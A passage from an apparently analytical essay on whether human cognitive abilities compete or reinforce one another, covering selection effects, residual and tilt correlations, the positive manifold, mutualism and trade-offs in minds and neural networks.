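*Clarifying the causes of consistent and inconsistent findings in genetics* describes a university that admits students who are good at academic work, sport or both. Academic and sporting ability correlate negatively among its students even if they are unrelated among applicants. *A Mechanism for Entanglement?* (2024), a paper on quantum physics that uses a similar example, warns that such correlations "do not support counterfactuals". If one of the athletes had been slower, she wouldn't have been better at algebra, and she might not have been admitted.

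The problem also arises when researchers define a group by the sum of the things they want to study. Questionnaires identify people as depressed by adding up their symptoms, so a study of depressed people alone selects people by that sum. *The proportion of non-depressed subjects in a study sample* gives this as a likely reason why the results of such analyses depend so heavily on how many non-depressed people take part.

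Selection is now at issue in a dispute about exceptional people. In *Recent discoveries on the acquisition of the highest levels of human performance*, Güllich, Barth and colleagues (2025) reviewed data on more than 34,000 top adult performers, including Nobel laureates, Olympic champions, composers and chess players. They accept that among young and less accomplished performers, those who do better early tend to do better later. But at the highest adult levels, they found that peak performance correlated negatively with early performance. They also report that 82% of international-level junior athletes never reach that level as seniors.

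The 82% figure isn't evidence that early success is a bad sign, because nearly everyone misses a very high bar, including most of the people with the best chance of clearing it. If youth and adult performance followed a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5, about 87 of every 100 people in the top 1% as youths would miss the top 1% as adults. The other 13 would still be 13 times as many as we would expect from 100 people chosen at random.

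The negative correlation is harder to explain. Punditokraterne's *Selektions bias* (2025), a post on a Danish blog, quotes Michel Nivard's objection that early and adult performance correlate positively in the population, and that looking only at the elite mechanically reverses the sign. The preprint *Studying the Best Can Mislead* supports this kind of objection with simulations and data on chess and athletics. It argues that selection alone can weaken or reverse a predictor among world-class adults, and that the size of this effect depends on how narrowly researchers define the elite.

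The objection assumes that selection depends on both abilities, as in the example of the top tenth, where the cutoff applied to their sum. If elite status depended only on adult performance, and the relationship were linear, selecting the top 1% of adults would shrink a correlation of 0.5 to about 0.18 but could not make it negative. The shrinkage alone can mislead. According to *Right-Tail Range Restriction*, some researchers concluded from weak correlations that cognitive ability plays no role in becoming an expert, and critics replied that studying only experts leaves out most of the variation in ability.

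The sign can reverse in this simple way only if early performance helps people enter the elite group in addition to affecting how good they become. This is plausible for athletes, since strong juniors get coaching and squad places that may keep them in the sport. It is less plausible for chess players chosen by adult ranking. Selection may therefore explain only part of what Güllich and colleagues found, unless the relationship is nonlinear.

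Even if their finding is entirely real, it gives little support to the idea that abilities oppose one another. It compares performance in one field at two ages, and doesn't show that making a child worse at chess would make her a better adult player. Güllich and colleagues also report that, compared with peers just below them, world-class performers had practised more disciplines when young and had spent less time on their own discipline. If that practice contributed to their success, time spent on one skill helped with another, the opposite of what we would expect from Hoel's principle. But these are also comparisons within an elite, so the same doubts apply.

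### Opposition created by removing the average

Statistically removing the general factor from ability scores can produce negative correlations between abilities whether or not those abilities compete. Some psychologists grant that abilities correlate positively overall, but look for trade-offs in what remains after this step. They reason that if differences in people's total mental resources hide competition between abilities, then statistically equalizing those resources should reveal it.

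Suppose that *K* tests all reflect the general factor equally, and that we measure each person's general level by averaging her scores. Her residual on a test is her score minus that average. If all the residuals have the same variance *v*, and *c* is the average covariance between two of them, then:

1. Each person's residuals add up to zero, so the variance of their sum is zero.
2. That variance is also *Kv* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c*, so *Kv* + *K*(*K* − 1)*c* = 0.
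3. Therefore *c* = −*v*/(*K* − 1), and the average residual correlation is *c*/*v* = −1/(*K* − 1).

The residual correlation is −1 with two tests, −0.33 with four, and −0.08 with thirteen. These correlations are negative whatever the tests measure, because nobody can score above her own average on every test. For example, someone who scores 70, 60 and 50 has an average of 60, so her residuals are +10, 0 and −10.

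If people with the same total resources divided them among *K* abilities in different ways, the average correlation between the abilities would also be −1/(*K* − 1), because their scores would add up to the same total. Real competition and subtracting an average therefore produce the same average correlation, so we can't use it to tell which one was responsible. The same caution applies to negative residuals among AI benchmarks.

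Factor analysis can avoid this result by estimating what the tests share separately from what is peculiar to each test, which is why the residuals in Spearman's table fell on both sides of zero. A negative residual correlation could therefore be informative if it were clearly lower than the method alone would produce, but researchers have to work out that figure first.

Coyle (2018), in *Non-g Factors Predict Educational and Occupational Criteria*, interprets such results as signs of a real trade-off. He reviews his own research on the SAT and ACT, two American college admissions tests, and on a military test battery that measures mathematical, verbal and technical abilities and mental speed. He and his colleagues removed a general factor, based on the military battery, from the admissions scores. The remaining part of the mathematics scores correlated positively with mathematical ability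 on the military battery (0.29) and negatively with verbal ability (−0.32). The remaining part of the verbal scores correlated positively with verbal ability (0.29) and negatively with mathematical ability (−0.25).

Coyle explains this with investment theories, which hold that time spent on mathematics improves mathematical ability at the expense of competing abilities. This may be true, but we would expect numbers like these even if it weren't. If we remove the average of several equally scaled tests from any score, the correlations between the remainder and those tests must add up to zero. Coyle calls the correlations with technical ability and speed negligible. If we count them as zero, the mathematics figures add up to −0.03 and the verbal figures to 0.04. His statistical models are more complicated than a simple average, so the totals didn't have to be so close to zero, but a positive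 correlation with one ability still makes negative correlations with the others more likely.

He also cites a result from Calvin and colleagues that looks even more like a by-product of the arithmetic. They studied 175,000 English students who took tests of verbal, quantitative and non-verbal reasoning, and found correlations between residuals and test scores ranging from −0.21 to 0.40. If the general factor were the plain average of the three tests, a residual that correlated at 0.40 with its own test would have to correlate at −0.20, on average, with the other two.

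A better argument for Coyle's view is that the negative correlations in his data involved verbal ability but not technical ability or speed. The zero total doesn't require that pattern. We would expect it if time spent on mathematics homework leaves less time for reading. But it could also happen if the general factor consists mostly of mathematical and verbal ability, because those two would then have to balance each other.

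### Ability tilt

Ability tilt is a person's score on one ability minus her score on another, usually mathematics minus verbal. *Exploring the Relationship between Cognitive Ability Tilt and Job Performance* gives the example of one person who scores 800 in mathematics and 600 in verbal on the SAT, and another who scores 500 and 300. Both have a tilt of 200 towards mathematics, but the first person is 300 points ahead on each test. Her verbal score is low only compared with her own mathematics score.

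Tilt does help predict which field people will go into. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth gave the SAT to gifted children at around age 12 and followed them into adulthood. Those who tilted towards mathematics were more likely to earn patents and become engineers, while those who tilted towards verbal ability were more likely to publish books and work in journalism. Coyle and his colleagues found similar patterns in college majors and jobs in a representative American sample. But the fact that people choose the field they are best at doesn't mean that their strength in it made them weaker elsewhere.

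Coyle also found that a tilt towards mathematics goes with higher mathematical and lower verbal ability on the military battery, and again took this as a sign of investment. Sorjonen, Melin and Nilsonne (2025), in *Still spurious*, reply that such correlations follow from how researchers calculate tilt. If *X* and *Y* are scores on the same scale, the correlation of their difference with a third score *Z* is

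*r*(*X* − *Y*, *Z*) = (*r*<sub>XZ</sub> − *r*<sub>YZ</sub>) / √(2(1 − *r*<sub>XY</sub>))

Suppose any two mathematics tests correlate at 0.8, as do any two verbal tests, and every mathematics test correlates at 0.6 with every verbal test. The tilt between one mathematics test and one verbal test will then correlate at 0.2/√0.8, or 0.22, with a second mathematics test and at −0.22 with a second verbal test. All the abilities in this example rise together, and the negative correlation appears only because two mathematics tests have more in common than a mathematics test and a verbal one. Coyle's correlations averaged about 0.28 in size.

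Defenders of tilt pointed out that it can predict job performance even after researchers account for the general factor and one of the two abilities. Sorjonen and colleagues reply that adding a tilt to a prediction that already includes one of its abilities is equivalent to adding the other ability. In their data on 476 twins, number and spatial scores both predicted verbal scores positively, with weights of 0.50 and 0.22. If we replace the spatial score with the tilt (number score minus spatial score), the weights become 0.72 for number and −0.22 for tilt. The predictions are the same, but the negative weight on tilt looks like a sign that the abilities oppose one another.

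Their statistical argument is convincing, and their less serious examples strengthen it. They say that, by Coyle's reasoning, we should also believe that some people have invested in a large head and have weaker verbal ability as a result.

But Sorjonen and colleagues do believe abilities compete for resources. They write that time, effort and energy are finite, so investing them in the violin always leaves less for long-distance running. Whether the two skills correlate positively "is not material to the tradeoff". They reject tilt as evidence for trade-offs but accept the fixed-budget claim, at least for investment. Their position is consistent, but having less time for running doesn't always make someone a worse runner, because she may have been wasting that time or training too much.

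Measuring people's tilt once can't properly test the investment theory, because researchers would need to compare people's verbal scores with what they would have scored had they spent less time on mathematics. Researchers could make this comparison by randomly assigning some students extra mathematics lessons in place of reading lessons, and others the reverse.

### What the positive manifold rules out

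The positive manifold refutes the compensation claim for the abilities that psychologists have measured. The negative correlations in selected groups and among residuals don't change this, since both kinds can appear when every correlation in the population is positive.

If one person outperforms another on every test in a set, that would refute the strict opposition claim for those tests. A positive correlation between the tests makes this more likely, but doesn't refute the claim by itself. If *K* normally distributed tests all correlate with one another at 0.5, the chance that one of two randomly chosen people leads on all of them is 2/(*K* + 1). That is two in three for two tests, and one in seven for thirteen tests, the number in the Wechsler battery. If the thirteen tests were unrelated, the chance would be one in 4,096.

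One in seven is a rough figure, since real correlations aren't all equal, but it doesn't need to be exact. If one person outscores another on all thirteen tests, that pair is enough to refute strict opposition among those tests, and a sample of thousands will contain a great many such pairs. With a hundred tests, the chance for any one pair falls to about 2%, and the positive manifold doesn't rule out losses on tasks that nobody has tested.

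It leaves the fixed-budget claim open, because in van Noordwijk and de Jong's model a correlation of 0.59 coexists with a perfect trade-off in every individual. There are also reasons to take the claim seriously that don't depend on correlations between people. Del Giudice and Crespi (2018), in *Basic Functional Trade-offs in Cognition*, argue that improving a cognitive system in one respect will typically worsen it in others. Their best-known example is that faster decisions tend to be less accurate because they use less information. "Typically" is weaker than Hoel's "necessarily", and the example concerns two qualities of performance on one task. Still, someone who hurries will make more mistakes than she would if she took her time, even if she is both faster and more accurate than her neighbour.

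The positive manifold also doesn't count against the claim that no system is best at every task. That claim covers all possible systems and tasks, while the manifold covers only people and a few dozen kinds of test. Even among people, if two abilities correlate at 0.5, the best mathematician and the best writer can easily be different people.

Kaura's inference is therefore half right. The correlations rule out compensation, but attention and memory could correlate positively across people even if Hoel's sliders described every one of them.

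Kaura also argues that savant abilities, including those that people acquire during their lives, don't always come with a notable loss, and thinks this would be harder to explain if the trade-offs were built into the algorithms. Acquired abilities let us compare one mind with itself, which is the right comparison for Hoel's claim. But these cases are rare, a loss can go unnoticed if nobody tested the affected ability beforehand, and Kaura admits that the kinds of brain injury behind some of them overwhelmingly cause severe impairments rather than new abilities.

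However, Kaura doesn't need to refute the fixed-budget claim. The case for a mind far above ours requires only that there be room for improvement, and the correlations help support that. If one person leads on all thirteen Wechsler subtests in one pair out of seven, then on average each person trails about one in fourteen of the others on all thirteen. The people who trail can't be at the limit of what a human mind can do on those tests, whatever trade-offs they face. We can't infer from this how close the best people are to that limit. In the budget model they have a larger *R*, and the model sets no maximum for it.

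## Why cognitive abilities rise together

In the budget model, each person's abilities compete for mental resources, and the positive manifold arises because some people have more resources than others. Kaura instead writes in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* that faculties "often lean on and facilitate each other". If so, improving one faculty should tend to improve others in the same person, whereas on Hoel's slider picture it would mostly make them worse.

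The main mechanisms that could produce the correlations between abilities across people are a common cause, overlapping samples of small processes, shared bottlenecks, and mutual help during growth. Not all of these involve abilities helping one another. Only the common-cause explanation requires a real capacity that makes the scores correlate, which Krakauer (2026) calls psychological *g* in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*.

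### A common cause

Spearman thought that a quantity he called mental energy powers all intellectual activity. Someone with more of it would do better on every test, so scores would correlate even if vocabulary and reasoning had no effect on each other. The tests would be like the mediocre thermometers described in *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017). Their readings rise and fall together because the temperature affects them all, but warming one thermometer with your thumb doesn't change the others.

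Nobody has found a single cause that makes cognitive abilities rise together. Researchers have proposed mental speed, working memory, brain size and the brain's capacity to rewire itself, among other things. In *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006), van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues accepted that such factors matter, but noted that none had won general acceptance as the single cause. There could still be a common cause that is hard to measure.

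Comparing species makes a common cause look more plausible. In *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity*, Cantlon and Piantadosi argue that humans differ from other primates mainly in how much information their brains can store and pass between systems in a given time. Humans do better even at simple memory and learning tasks, which a special instinct for language or social life wouldn't explain. They make no claim about differences within a species. They also think that better social reasoning or tool use would help little unless the systems for learning, memory and inference could use the results, so faculties can share a common cause and also depend on one another.

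### Overlapping samples

In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that a general factor can appear even if no general ability produces it. If the mind contains many small, unrelated processes and each test uses a random selection of them, any two tests will have some processes in common, and someone who is good at those will do better on both.

If a test score is the sum of a person's levels on the processes the test uses, and all the processes vary equally between people, the correlation between two tests that use the same number of processes is the fraction of each test's processes that the other also uses. When each test uses half of all the processes, about half of those in one test will also be in the other, so the correlation will be about 0.5, as on the Wechsler battery.

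More generally, if one test uses a fraction *p* of the processes and another uses a fraction *q*, their correlation averages √*p* × √*q*. This has the same form as Spearman's rule for a common factor, with √*p* and √*q* in place of the tests' correlations with that factor. Factor analysis would therefore find a general factor even if no process contributed to every test.

Improving one process would help with every test that uses it but wouldn't improve any other process. Van der Maas and colleagues (2017) write that, on this theory, the positive manifold is essentially a measurement artefact, because tests that each measured a single process wouldn't correlate.

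Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck objected that some very narrow tests correlate highly with *g*, although a narrow test should use few processes. Repeating digits forwards and repeating them backwards are closely related tasks but correlate only modestly. Brain damage can also impair one ability and spare others that usually correlate with it. The 2017 paper questions how robust these findings are. The objection about brain damage is weaker if some processes contribute to only a few tests, since damage to those processes would affect only those tests.

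### Shared bottlenecks

Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, revises Thomson's idea. As *Modern Assessments of Intelligence Must Be Fair and Equitable* explains, the theory assumes that tests draw more often on general executive processes, such as controlling attention and keeping information in mind, than on processes specialised for one kind of content, such as words or shapes.

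According to *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory*, the theory holds that strength in one verbal process can make up for weakness in another, but nothing can make up for a weak executive process.

In a simplified model, people solve a problem only if they keep track of it and also carry out the verbal or spatial step it requires. Suppose Fay keeps track of 90% of problems and Gus keeps track of 50%. When they keep track, Fay succeeds at 70% of verbal steps and 60% of spatial ones, and Gus at 90% and 80%. Fay then solves 63% of the verbal problems and 54% of the spatial ones, compared with 45% and 40% for Gus, so she does better on both tests even though his verbal and spatial faculties are better.

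This is real dependence, but it runs in one direction. Verbal skill leans on attention and attention gets nothing in return.

If executive processes are bottlenecks, correlations should be strongest among people whose executive processes are weak. *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* lists this pattern among the findings that the theory explains. Another is the worst performance rule, under which people's slowest responses on a task predict their intelligence better than their fastest do, as we would expect if lapses of attention matter. But van der Maas and colleagues found that studies had not consistently replicated the weakening of correlations as ability rises. That pattern is therefore shaky support for both process overlap theory and Hoel.

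### Mutual help during growth

Mutualism, the alternative proposed in the 2006 paper, comes from ecology. Suppose that lakes with clearer water also have more kinds of plants and animals. Perhaps the parts of each lake help one another to flourish, rather than all depending on a single quantity that makes lakes good. Short-term memory and mental strategies may help each other in a similar way. A better memory helps a child develop better strategies, which then let her use her memory more efficiently.

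The model describes how each ability grows:

d*x*<sub>i</sub>/d*t* = *a*<sub>i</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>(1 − *x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>) + *a*<sub>i</sub> Σ<sub>j≠i</sub> *M*<sub>ij</sub>*x*<sub>j</sub>*x*<sub>i</sub>/*K*<sub>i</sub>

Here *x*<sub>i</sub> is a person's level in ability *i*, and *a*<sub>i</sub> sets how fast it grows. *K*<sub>i</sub> is the level at which the ability would stop growing without the influence of other abilities, because of limits such as the size of the relevant part of the brain. *M*<sub>ij</sub> is the effect of ability *j* on ability *i*. The first term makes growth speed up and then slow as the ability approaches its limit. The second term adds the influence of the other abilities, which speeds growth up, or slows it if *M* is negative.

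Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero. For two abilities that affect each other equally, this happens when

*x*<sub>1</sub> = *K*<sub>1</sub> + *Mx*<sub>2</sub>  and  *x*<sub>2</sub> = *K*<sub>2</sub> + *Mx*<sub>1</sub>

Substituting the second equation into the first gives *x*<sub>1</sub> = (*K*<sub>1</sub> + *MK*<sub>2</sub>)/(1 − *M*²). In the table, *K*<sub>1</sub> stays at 1 while *K*<sub>2</sub> rises from 1 to 2. The last column gives the correlation between the two abilities across people, which is 2*M*/(1 + *M*²) if *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> are independent and have equal variance.

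| *M* | *x*<sub>1</sub> when *K*<sub>2</sub> = 1 | *x*<sub>1</sub> when *K*<sub>2</sub> = 2 | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.43 | 1.76 | 0.55 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 0.77 | 0.44 | −0.55 |

Raising the limit on the second ability also improves the first when *M* is 0.3, as Kaura would expect, but makes it worse when *M* is −0.3, as in Hoel's slider picture. The equation allows both, so the sign of *M* is an empirical question.

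Human abilities correlate at about 0.5, but we can infer the sign of *M* from the last column only if the limits *K*<sub>1</sub> and *K*<sub>2</sub> are independent. If the limits correlated at 0.8, perhaps because of a common cause, *M* = −0.3 would still produce a correlation of 0.45 between the abilities, much as unequal budgets hid the trade-off in the budget model.

When there are many abilities, even very weak help between them is enough to make them correlate. Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities whose limits were uncorrelated, and set every *M* to 0.05. The correlations were close to 0.5, and factor analysis found a single general factor, although the model doesn't contain one. Each ability gets a little help from each of the other fifteen, and on average ends up about four times as high as it would have alone. In this model, one person might do well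 on every test mainly because of an excellent memory, and another mainly because of a gift for language.

The model also allows for some opposition between abilities. When the researchers varied the values of *M* around the same average so that about a fifth were negative, the positive manifold remained. As an example of a negative influence, they suggest that becoming an expert at chess may leave no time to specialise in anything else.

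### Telling the explanations apart

The explanations differ most clearly in what happens to one person when one of her faculties improves.

| Explanation | Effect of improving one faculty | Do faculties depend on one another? |
|---|---|---|
| Common cause | Other faculties stay the same unless the common cause changes | No |
| Overlapping samples | Every test that uses the faculty improves, but other faculties stay the same | No |
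| Process overlap | Better executive processes make specialised ones more useful | Yes, in one direction |
| Mutualism | Other faculties grow as well | Yes, usually in both directions |

Testing many people once each can't always distinguish mutualism from a common factor. When all the influences between abilities are equal, mutualism implies exactly the same correlations as a common factor that affects every test equally.

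Changes with age do little to distinguish mutualism from a common cause. Children's test scores before the age of three barely predict their scores at 18, which fits mutualism because a person's final level in the model doesn't depend on where she started. But van der Maas and colleagues found that predictions also improve with age in a model that has the same growth curve but a common cause instead of mutual help.

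Another critic, Gilles Gignac, argued that *g* is already stable in early childhood, when mutualism should still be strengthening the correlations. But when *M* was raised from 0.05 to 0.065 in the simulation, the correlations reached full strength before the average level of ability began to rise. Gignac's objection therefore doesn't rule out mutualism, but since the theory can fit both a *g* that is stable early and one that strengthens through childhood, neither finding would give it much support.

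The 2006 paper proposes a better test, which is to look for a variable that correlates perfectly with *g*. Finding one would count heavily against mutualism. No one has found one, but we would also expect there to be none if *g* came from overlapping samples.

### Vocabulary and reasoning over time

The most direct evidence that abilities help each other comes from testing the same people repeatedly. For Kievit, Lindenberger and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, 785 people aged 14 to 25 defined words and completed visual patterns. About a year and a half later, 566 of them took both tests again. The researchers modelled the change in each score like this:

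change in reasoning = *β* × earlier reasoning + *γ* × earlier vocabulary

The equation for vocabulary is the same with the two abilities swapped. *β* was negative, partly because people with high scores have less room to improve. *γ* measures whether one ability predicts growth in the other. Its standardised value was positive in both directions, at 0.20 from vocabulary to reasoning and 0.14 from reasoning to vocabulary.

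A model with both effects fitted the data much better than one in which only a general factor grew. It also fitted better than investment theory, in which people use reasoning to acquire knowledge but knowledge doesn't improve reasoning.

Measurement error could produce part of this result. Someone who scores much lower on reasoning than her vocabulary predicts may have had a bad day, in which case she will probably do better next time. Suppose that nobody's true ability changes, the two tests correlate at 0.5, and the reasoning test correlates with itself at 0.9 when people retake it. Vocabulary would then predict gains in reasoning at about 0.15, even if neither ability affected the other.

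The replication partly addresses this problem. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, analysed three rounds of tests on 227 children aged six to eight and adjusted for the tests' reliability. The effects were 0.33 and 0.45 from vocabulary to reasoning, and 0.22 and 0.28 from reasoning to vocabulary. These were larger than in adolescents, as the 2017 paper had predicted. The adjustment was based on how well the items within each test agree, so it wouldn't fully remove the effect of a child having a bad day, but that seems unlikely to explain effects this large.

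The researchers also checked that their method wasn't biased towards mutualism. They simulated 1,000 datasets from a model with a growing general factor, and the method correctly selected that model for 999 of them.

Even so, these studies only observed children. A large vocabulary might directly help a child with a visual puzzle by letting them put its rules into words. It might also impress a teacher, who then gives the child harder work in every subject. In that case the help comes through the school, and we couldn't assume that the two abilities would help each other in a mind that learned some other way.

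Children who improved more than expected on one test tended to do so on the other too, so something outside the model was probably raising both. Kievit and colleagues think a general factor and mutual help between abilities (mutualism) most likely operate together. *Evolving networks of human intelligence*, a review by Savi, Marsman and van der Maas (2021), cites six studies that favour mutualism over a general factor. That is encouraging for mutualism, but it is van der Maas's own theory, and he co-wrote the review and at least two of the six studies. The current version of the theory also includes overlapping samples and central factors such as working memory, so it is no longer entirely separate from the rival explanations.

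Abilities don't help each other in every pairing or in every person. Researchers have found positive effects between many abilities, but not necessarily all, according to the replication. In a study cited in the 2017 paper, IQ and reading influenced each other's growth in typical readers but not in persistently poor readers.

### Schooling and training

If cognitive abilities strongly helped each other, teaching people one skill should noticeably improve others. Stuart Ritchie, Timothy Bates and Ian Deary tested something close to this in 2015, with data from 1,091 people who had taken an intelligence test at age 11 and ten varied cognitive tests at age 70. People with more schooling did better at 70 than their scores at 11 would predict. The best-fitting model linked schooling directly to particular skills, with no effect on the general factor.

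This fits a common cause that schooling doesn't change. It is harder to explain by mutualism, because improvements in some skills should have spread to the rest and shown up at least partly as a rise in *g*. But people weren't randomly assigned to stay at school, and a small general improvement could be hard to detect six decades later.

In 2017 Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet pooled studies of whether training in chess, music or working memory improves other cognitive and academic skills. The benefits were smaller in better-designed studies, such as those whose control group also did an engaging activity. Sala and Gobet concluded that far transfer, meaning improvement in abilities unlike the one trained, rarely occurs.

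Training may fail to transfer because it improves an ability without improving the faculty behind it. In 1980 Anders Ericsson and his colleagues described a student who learned to repeat 79 digits after hearing them once, largely by treating groups of digits as running times. He could still repeat only about six letters, so it would be misleading to say that his memory in general had improved.

The transfer that mutualism predicts between abilities can be small. In the simulation with 16 abilities, raising the limit on one ability improves each of the others by a sixth as much as it improves that ability. Training that improved one ability by half a standard deviation in this way would therefore improve each of the others by only 0.08 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 2,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting that. If the training didn't raise the limit,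 its benefits would fade, because each ability would return to the same final level. Abilities can therefore correlate at 0.5 even when practising one has little noticeable effect on the others.

Training the ability that correlates most strongly with *g* may not raise the others either. In one simulation by van der Maas and colleagues, the ability with the strongest correlation helped all the others most. When they reversed the influences, the same ability still had the strongest correlation, but because it received the most help.

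Weak transfer therefore doesn't refute mutualism, but it counts against the strong reading of Kaura's claim that improving almost any faculty would substantially improve the rest. It doesn't support the sliders either, since for that, improving one ability would have to make others worse. The studies of vocabulary and reasoning are better evidence for Kaura's claim, but they cover only two abilities.

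### Mutual help on a fixed budget

Even if abilities do help each other, the fixed-budget claim could still be true. In the example with two abilities, *K*<sub>2</sub> rose from 1 to 2 while *K*<sub>1</sub> stayed the same. Suppose instead that the two limits depend on a shared resource and must add up to 2. If *M* is 0.3, moving half a unit from *K*<sub>1</sub> to *K*<sub>2</sub> raises the second ability from 1.43 to 1.81 but lowers the first from 1.43 to 1.04. The stronger second ability makes up for only part of the first ability's loss.

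The result can differ when one ability depends heavily on another. *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* points out that two abilities need not influence each other equally. Kievit and colleagues cite a study in which vocabulary predicted gains in reading comprehension, but reading comprehension didn't predict gains in vocabulary.

A student might do badly at mathematics mostly because she has trouble reading the problems. If reading affects her mathematics with a strength of 1.5, mathematics affects her reading with a strength of only 0.2, and both limits are 1, her mathematics settles at 3.57 and her reading at 1.71. Moving half a unit of resources from mathematics to reading raises her reading to 2.29 and her mathematics to 3.93.

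She has improved at both on the same budget, so she started inside her performance frontier. Nobody knows how many pairs of real abilities are like this. The model also shouldn't be used to plan her timetable, because taken literally it implies that she should give up mathematics lessons altogether.

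## Trade-offs that have been demonstrated in minds

Hoel's best evidence comes from cases in which a mind's gain comes with an observable loss. Whether other minds face the same trade-off depends on its source. If the task itself imposes the trade-off, every mind faces it. If it comes from finite capacity, a larger mind may escape it. If it comes from biology, such as the energy that neurons use, a mind made of something else may never face it. These sources overlap, because biological constraints often work by limiting capacity.

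### Performance, efficiency, robustness and flexibility

Del Giudice and Crespi organise cognitive trade-offs around four properties of any system that has a function. Performance is how well the system produces the intended result, and efficiency is how little time, energy, memory or machinery it uses. Robustness is how well it keeps working despite noise or damage. Flexibility is the range of inputs it can handle, including new ones. Any two of these can trade off against each other, and so can different aspects of efficiency or of robustness.

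| Trade-off | Example | Main source of the cost | What can ease it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency and performance | Quick decisions use less evidence | The task, if evidence arrives gradually | Better use of each piece of evidence |
| Efficiency and robustness | Backup parts take energy and space | Capacity | More resources |
| Efficiency and flexibility | Habits are fast but hard to change | Capacity | Keeping both habits and planning |
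| Performance and robustness | A curve that fits a few points closely also fits their noise | The task, if data are scarce | More data, or averaging many curves |
| Performance and flexibility | Insects that eat many plants may choose less accurately among them | Capacity, often biological | More time or a larger brain |
| Robustness and flexibility | A system that dismisses odd pictures as noise misses new aircraft | The task | Clearer pictures |
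| Two aspects of efficiency | Stored answers save time but use memory | Capacity | More memory |
| Two aspects of robustness | A thermostat that resists slow changes amplifies fast ones | The task | Anticipating the changes |

Speed and accuracy trade off because evidence is noisy and takes time to collect. Suppose Hal is trying to tell whether a distant animal is a wolf or a dog. Each glance gives him the right answer 60% of the time, independently of the others, and he goes with the majority. He will be right 65% of the time after three glances and 73% after nine. If he can only take one glance at a time, being more accurate takes him longer.

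But if Ida's glances are right 70% of the time, she will be right 78% of the time after three glances. She is faster and more accurate than Hal is after nine, although she too would be more accurate if she took longer. Both of them have to trade speed for accuracy, but Ida has better options because her glances are more reliable.

Solving a Rubik's cube illustrates the trade-off between time and memory. Griffiths (2020) explains in *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* that a computer can solve any scrambled cube in at most 20 moves by looking up the answer in a gigantic table. The fastest people need around 50 moves, but their methods fit in a short booklet. Someone with a much larger memory could store more of the table and solve the cube in fewer moves, without getting worse at anything else.

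Of these examples, the thermostat comes closest to strict opposition. A thermostat that responds more strongly to temperature changes is better at cancelling slow changes, such as the room cooling at night, but it amplifies fast ones, such as those from another heater that switches on and off every few minutes. Engineers can prove that, for this kind of feedback control, the improvement on slow changes exactly equals the loss on fast ones.

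As with the no-free-lunch theorems, the loss matters only if the fast changes occur. A controller that receives advance notice of when the other heater will switch on can also adjust beforehand instead of reacting. Del Giudice and Crespi note a conjecture that something similar holds more generally in biology, but nobody has thoroughly explored it.

Minds can often avoid a trade-off by keeping more than one method. A commuter who drives to work by habit hardly has to think, but when a bridge closes he may keep driving towards it for days. Planning a route from a mental map takes more time and memory, but lets him change course as soon as he hears about the closure. The brain seems to learn both habits and maps. It also has a fast, inaccurate circuit for reacting to predators and a slower, more accurate one. A mind with two methods has to decide which to use, a problem Tooby also raised about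 his bundle of programs.

A system can also give up one property to relieve a conflict between two others. A single complicated curve drawn through ten data points will follow their noise, while a straight line may miss a real bend. Averaging many complicated curves can capture the bend and cancel much of the noise, but takes more computing. In some systems, designers can relieve the conflict without giving up a third property, by rearranging the same components in a more robust way.

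Most of these examples support the fixed-budget claim if the system already uses its budget well. They are weaker evidence that one ability opposes another, because Del Giudice and Crespi restrict their framework to single systems with one fairly well-defined function. They write that it doesn't directly cover competition between systems with different functions. Hoel would need that kind of competition for attention and memory to oppose each other.

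### Sharing speeds up learning but limits multitasking

When two tasks depend on the same mental representations, learning one can make the other easier to learn, but the two can then interfere with each other when done at the same time. Musslick and Cohen (2021), in *Rationalizing constraints on the capacity for cognitive control*, use this to explain why people can walk and talk at once but can't do mental arithmetic while planning a grocery list.

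Suppose someone can already read words aloud and name the colour of their ink, and now has to learn to press a different button for each word. She can learn this quickly by reusing the representation of words she uses for reading. But if she sees "green" printed in red and tries to press its button while naming the ink colour, the word will also prompt her to say "green". She could avoid this by building a separate representation for the buttons, which would take longer to learn.

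Sharing representations between tasks lets a network learn more tasks but do fewer at once. Suppose a network has ten kinds of input and ten kinds of response, each with its own representation, and learns to connect every input to every response. It can do 100 tasks with 20 representations, whereas giving each task its own pair would take 200. But it can safely do only one task at a time, because if it tries to connect input 1 to response 1 and input 2 to response 2, input 1 may also trigger response 2. If it used the same 20 representations for only ten tasks, with no overlap, it could do all ten at once.

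*Universal limits to parallel processing capability of network architectures* (Petri, Musslick and colleagues, 2017) tested these rules by training 480 small networks on between 4 and 30 tasks. Two tasks counted as conflicting if they shared an input or a response, or if a third task linked them as in the example. The size of a network's largest set of tasks without a conflict almost perfectly matched the number of tasks it could do at once with over 90% accuracy.

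Calculations for larger networks show that if somebody can choose tasks that don't conflict, the number a network can do at once grows in proportion to its size. If circumstances determine the tasks, the expected number grows much more slowly. A bigger network therefore doesn't remove the problem while its tasks share representations. These calculations treat interference as all-or-nothing and equal in both directions, which it isn't in real brains. But *Navigating the Trade-Off between Multi-Task Learning and Learning to Multitask* (2020) found the same trade-off in deeper networks with more complex tasks. It also found that training the network on tasks either one at a time or together could control the trade-off.

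Practice can reduce interference between tasks in people too. In a standard experiment, participants respond to one stimulus and then to another soon after. The shorter the gap between the stimuli, the longer participants take to respond to the second. Musslick and Cohen report that practising both tasks together can reduce this delay, and in some studies eliminated it. As people practise, the brain's representations of the two tasks can separate, and greater separation predicts greater improvement.

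Tasks interfere with each other because of how a mind has learned them, and the interference often disappears when the mind does them in turn. In *Efficiency of learning vs. processing* (2020), Musslick and Cohen argue that a brain might learn tasks this way because learning a task quickly brings rewards now, which may be worth more than being able to do it alongside another task later.

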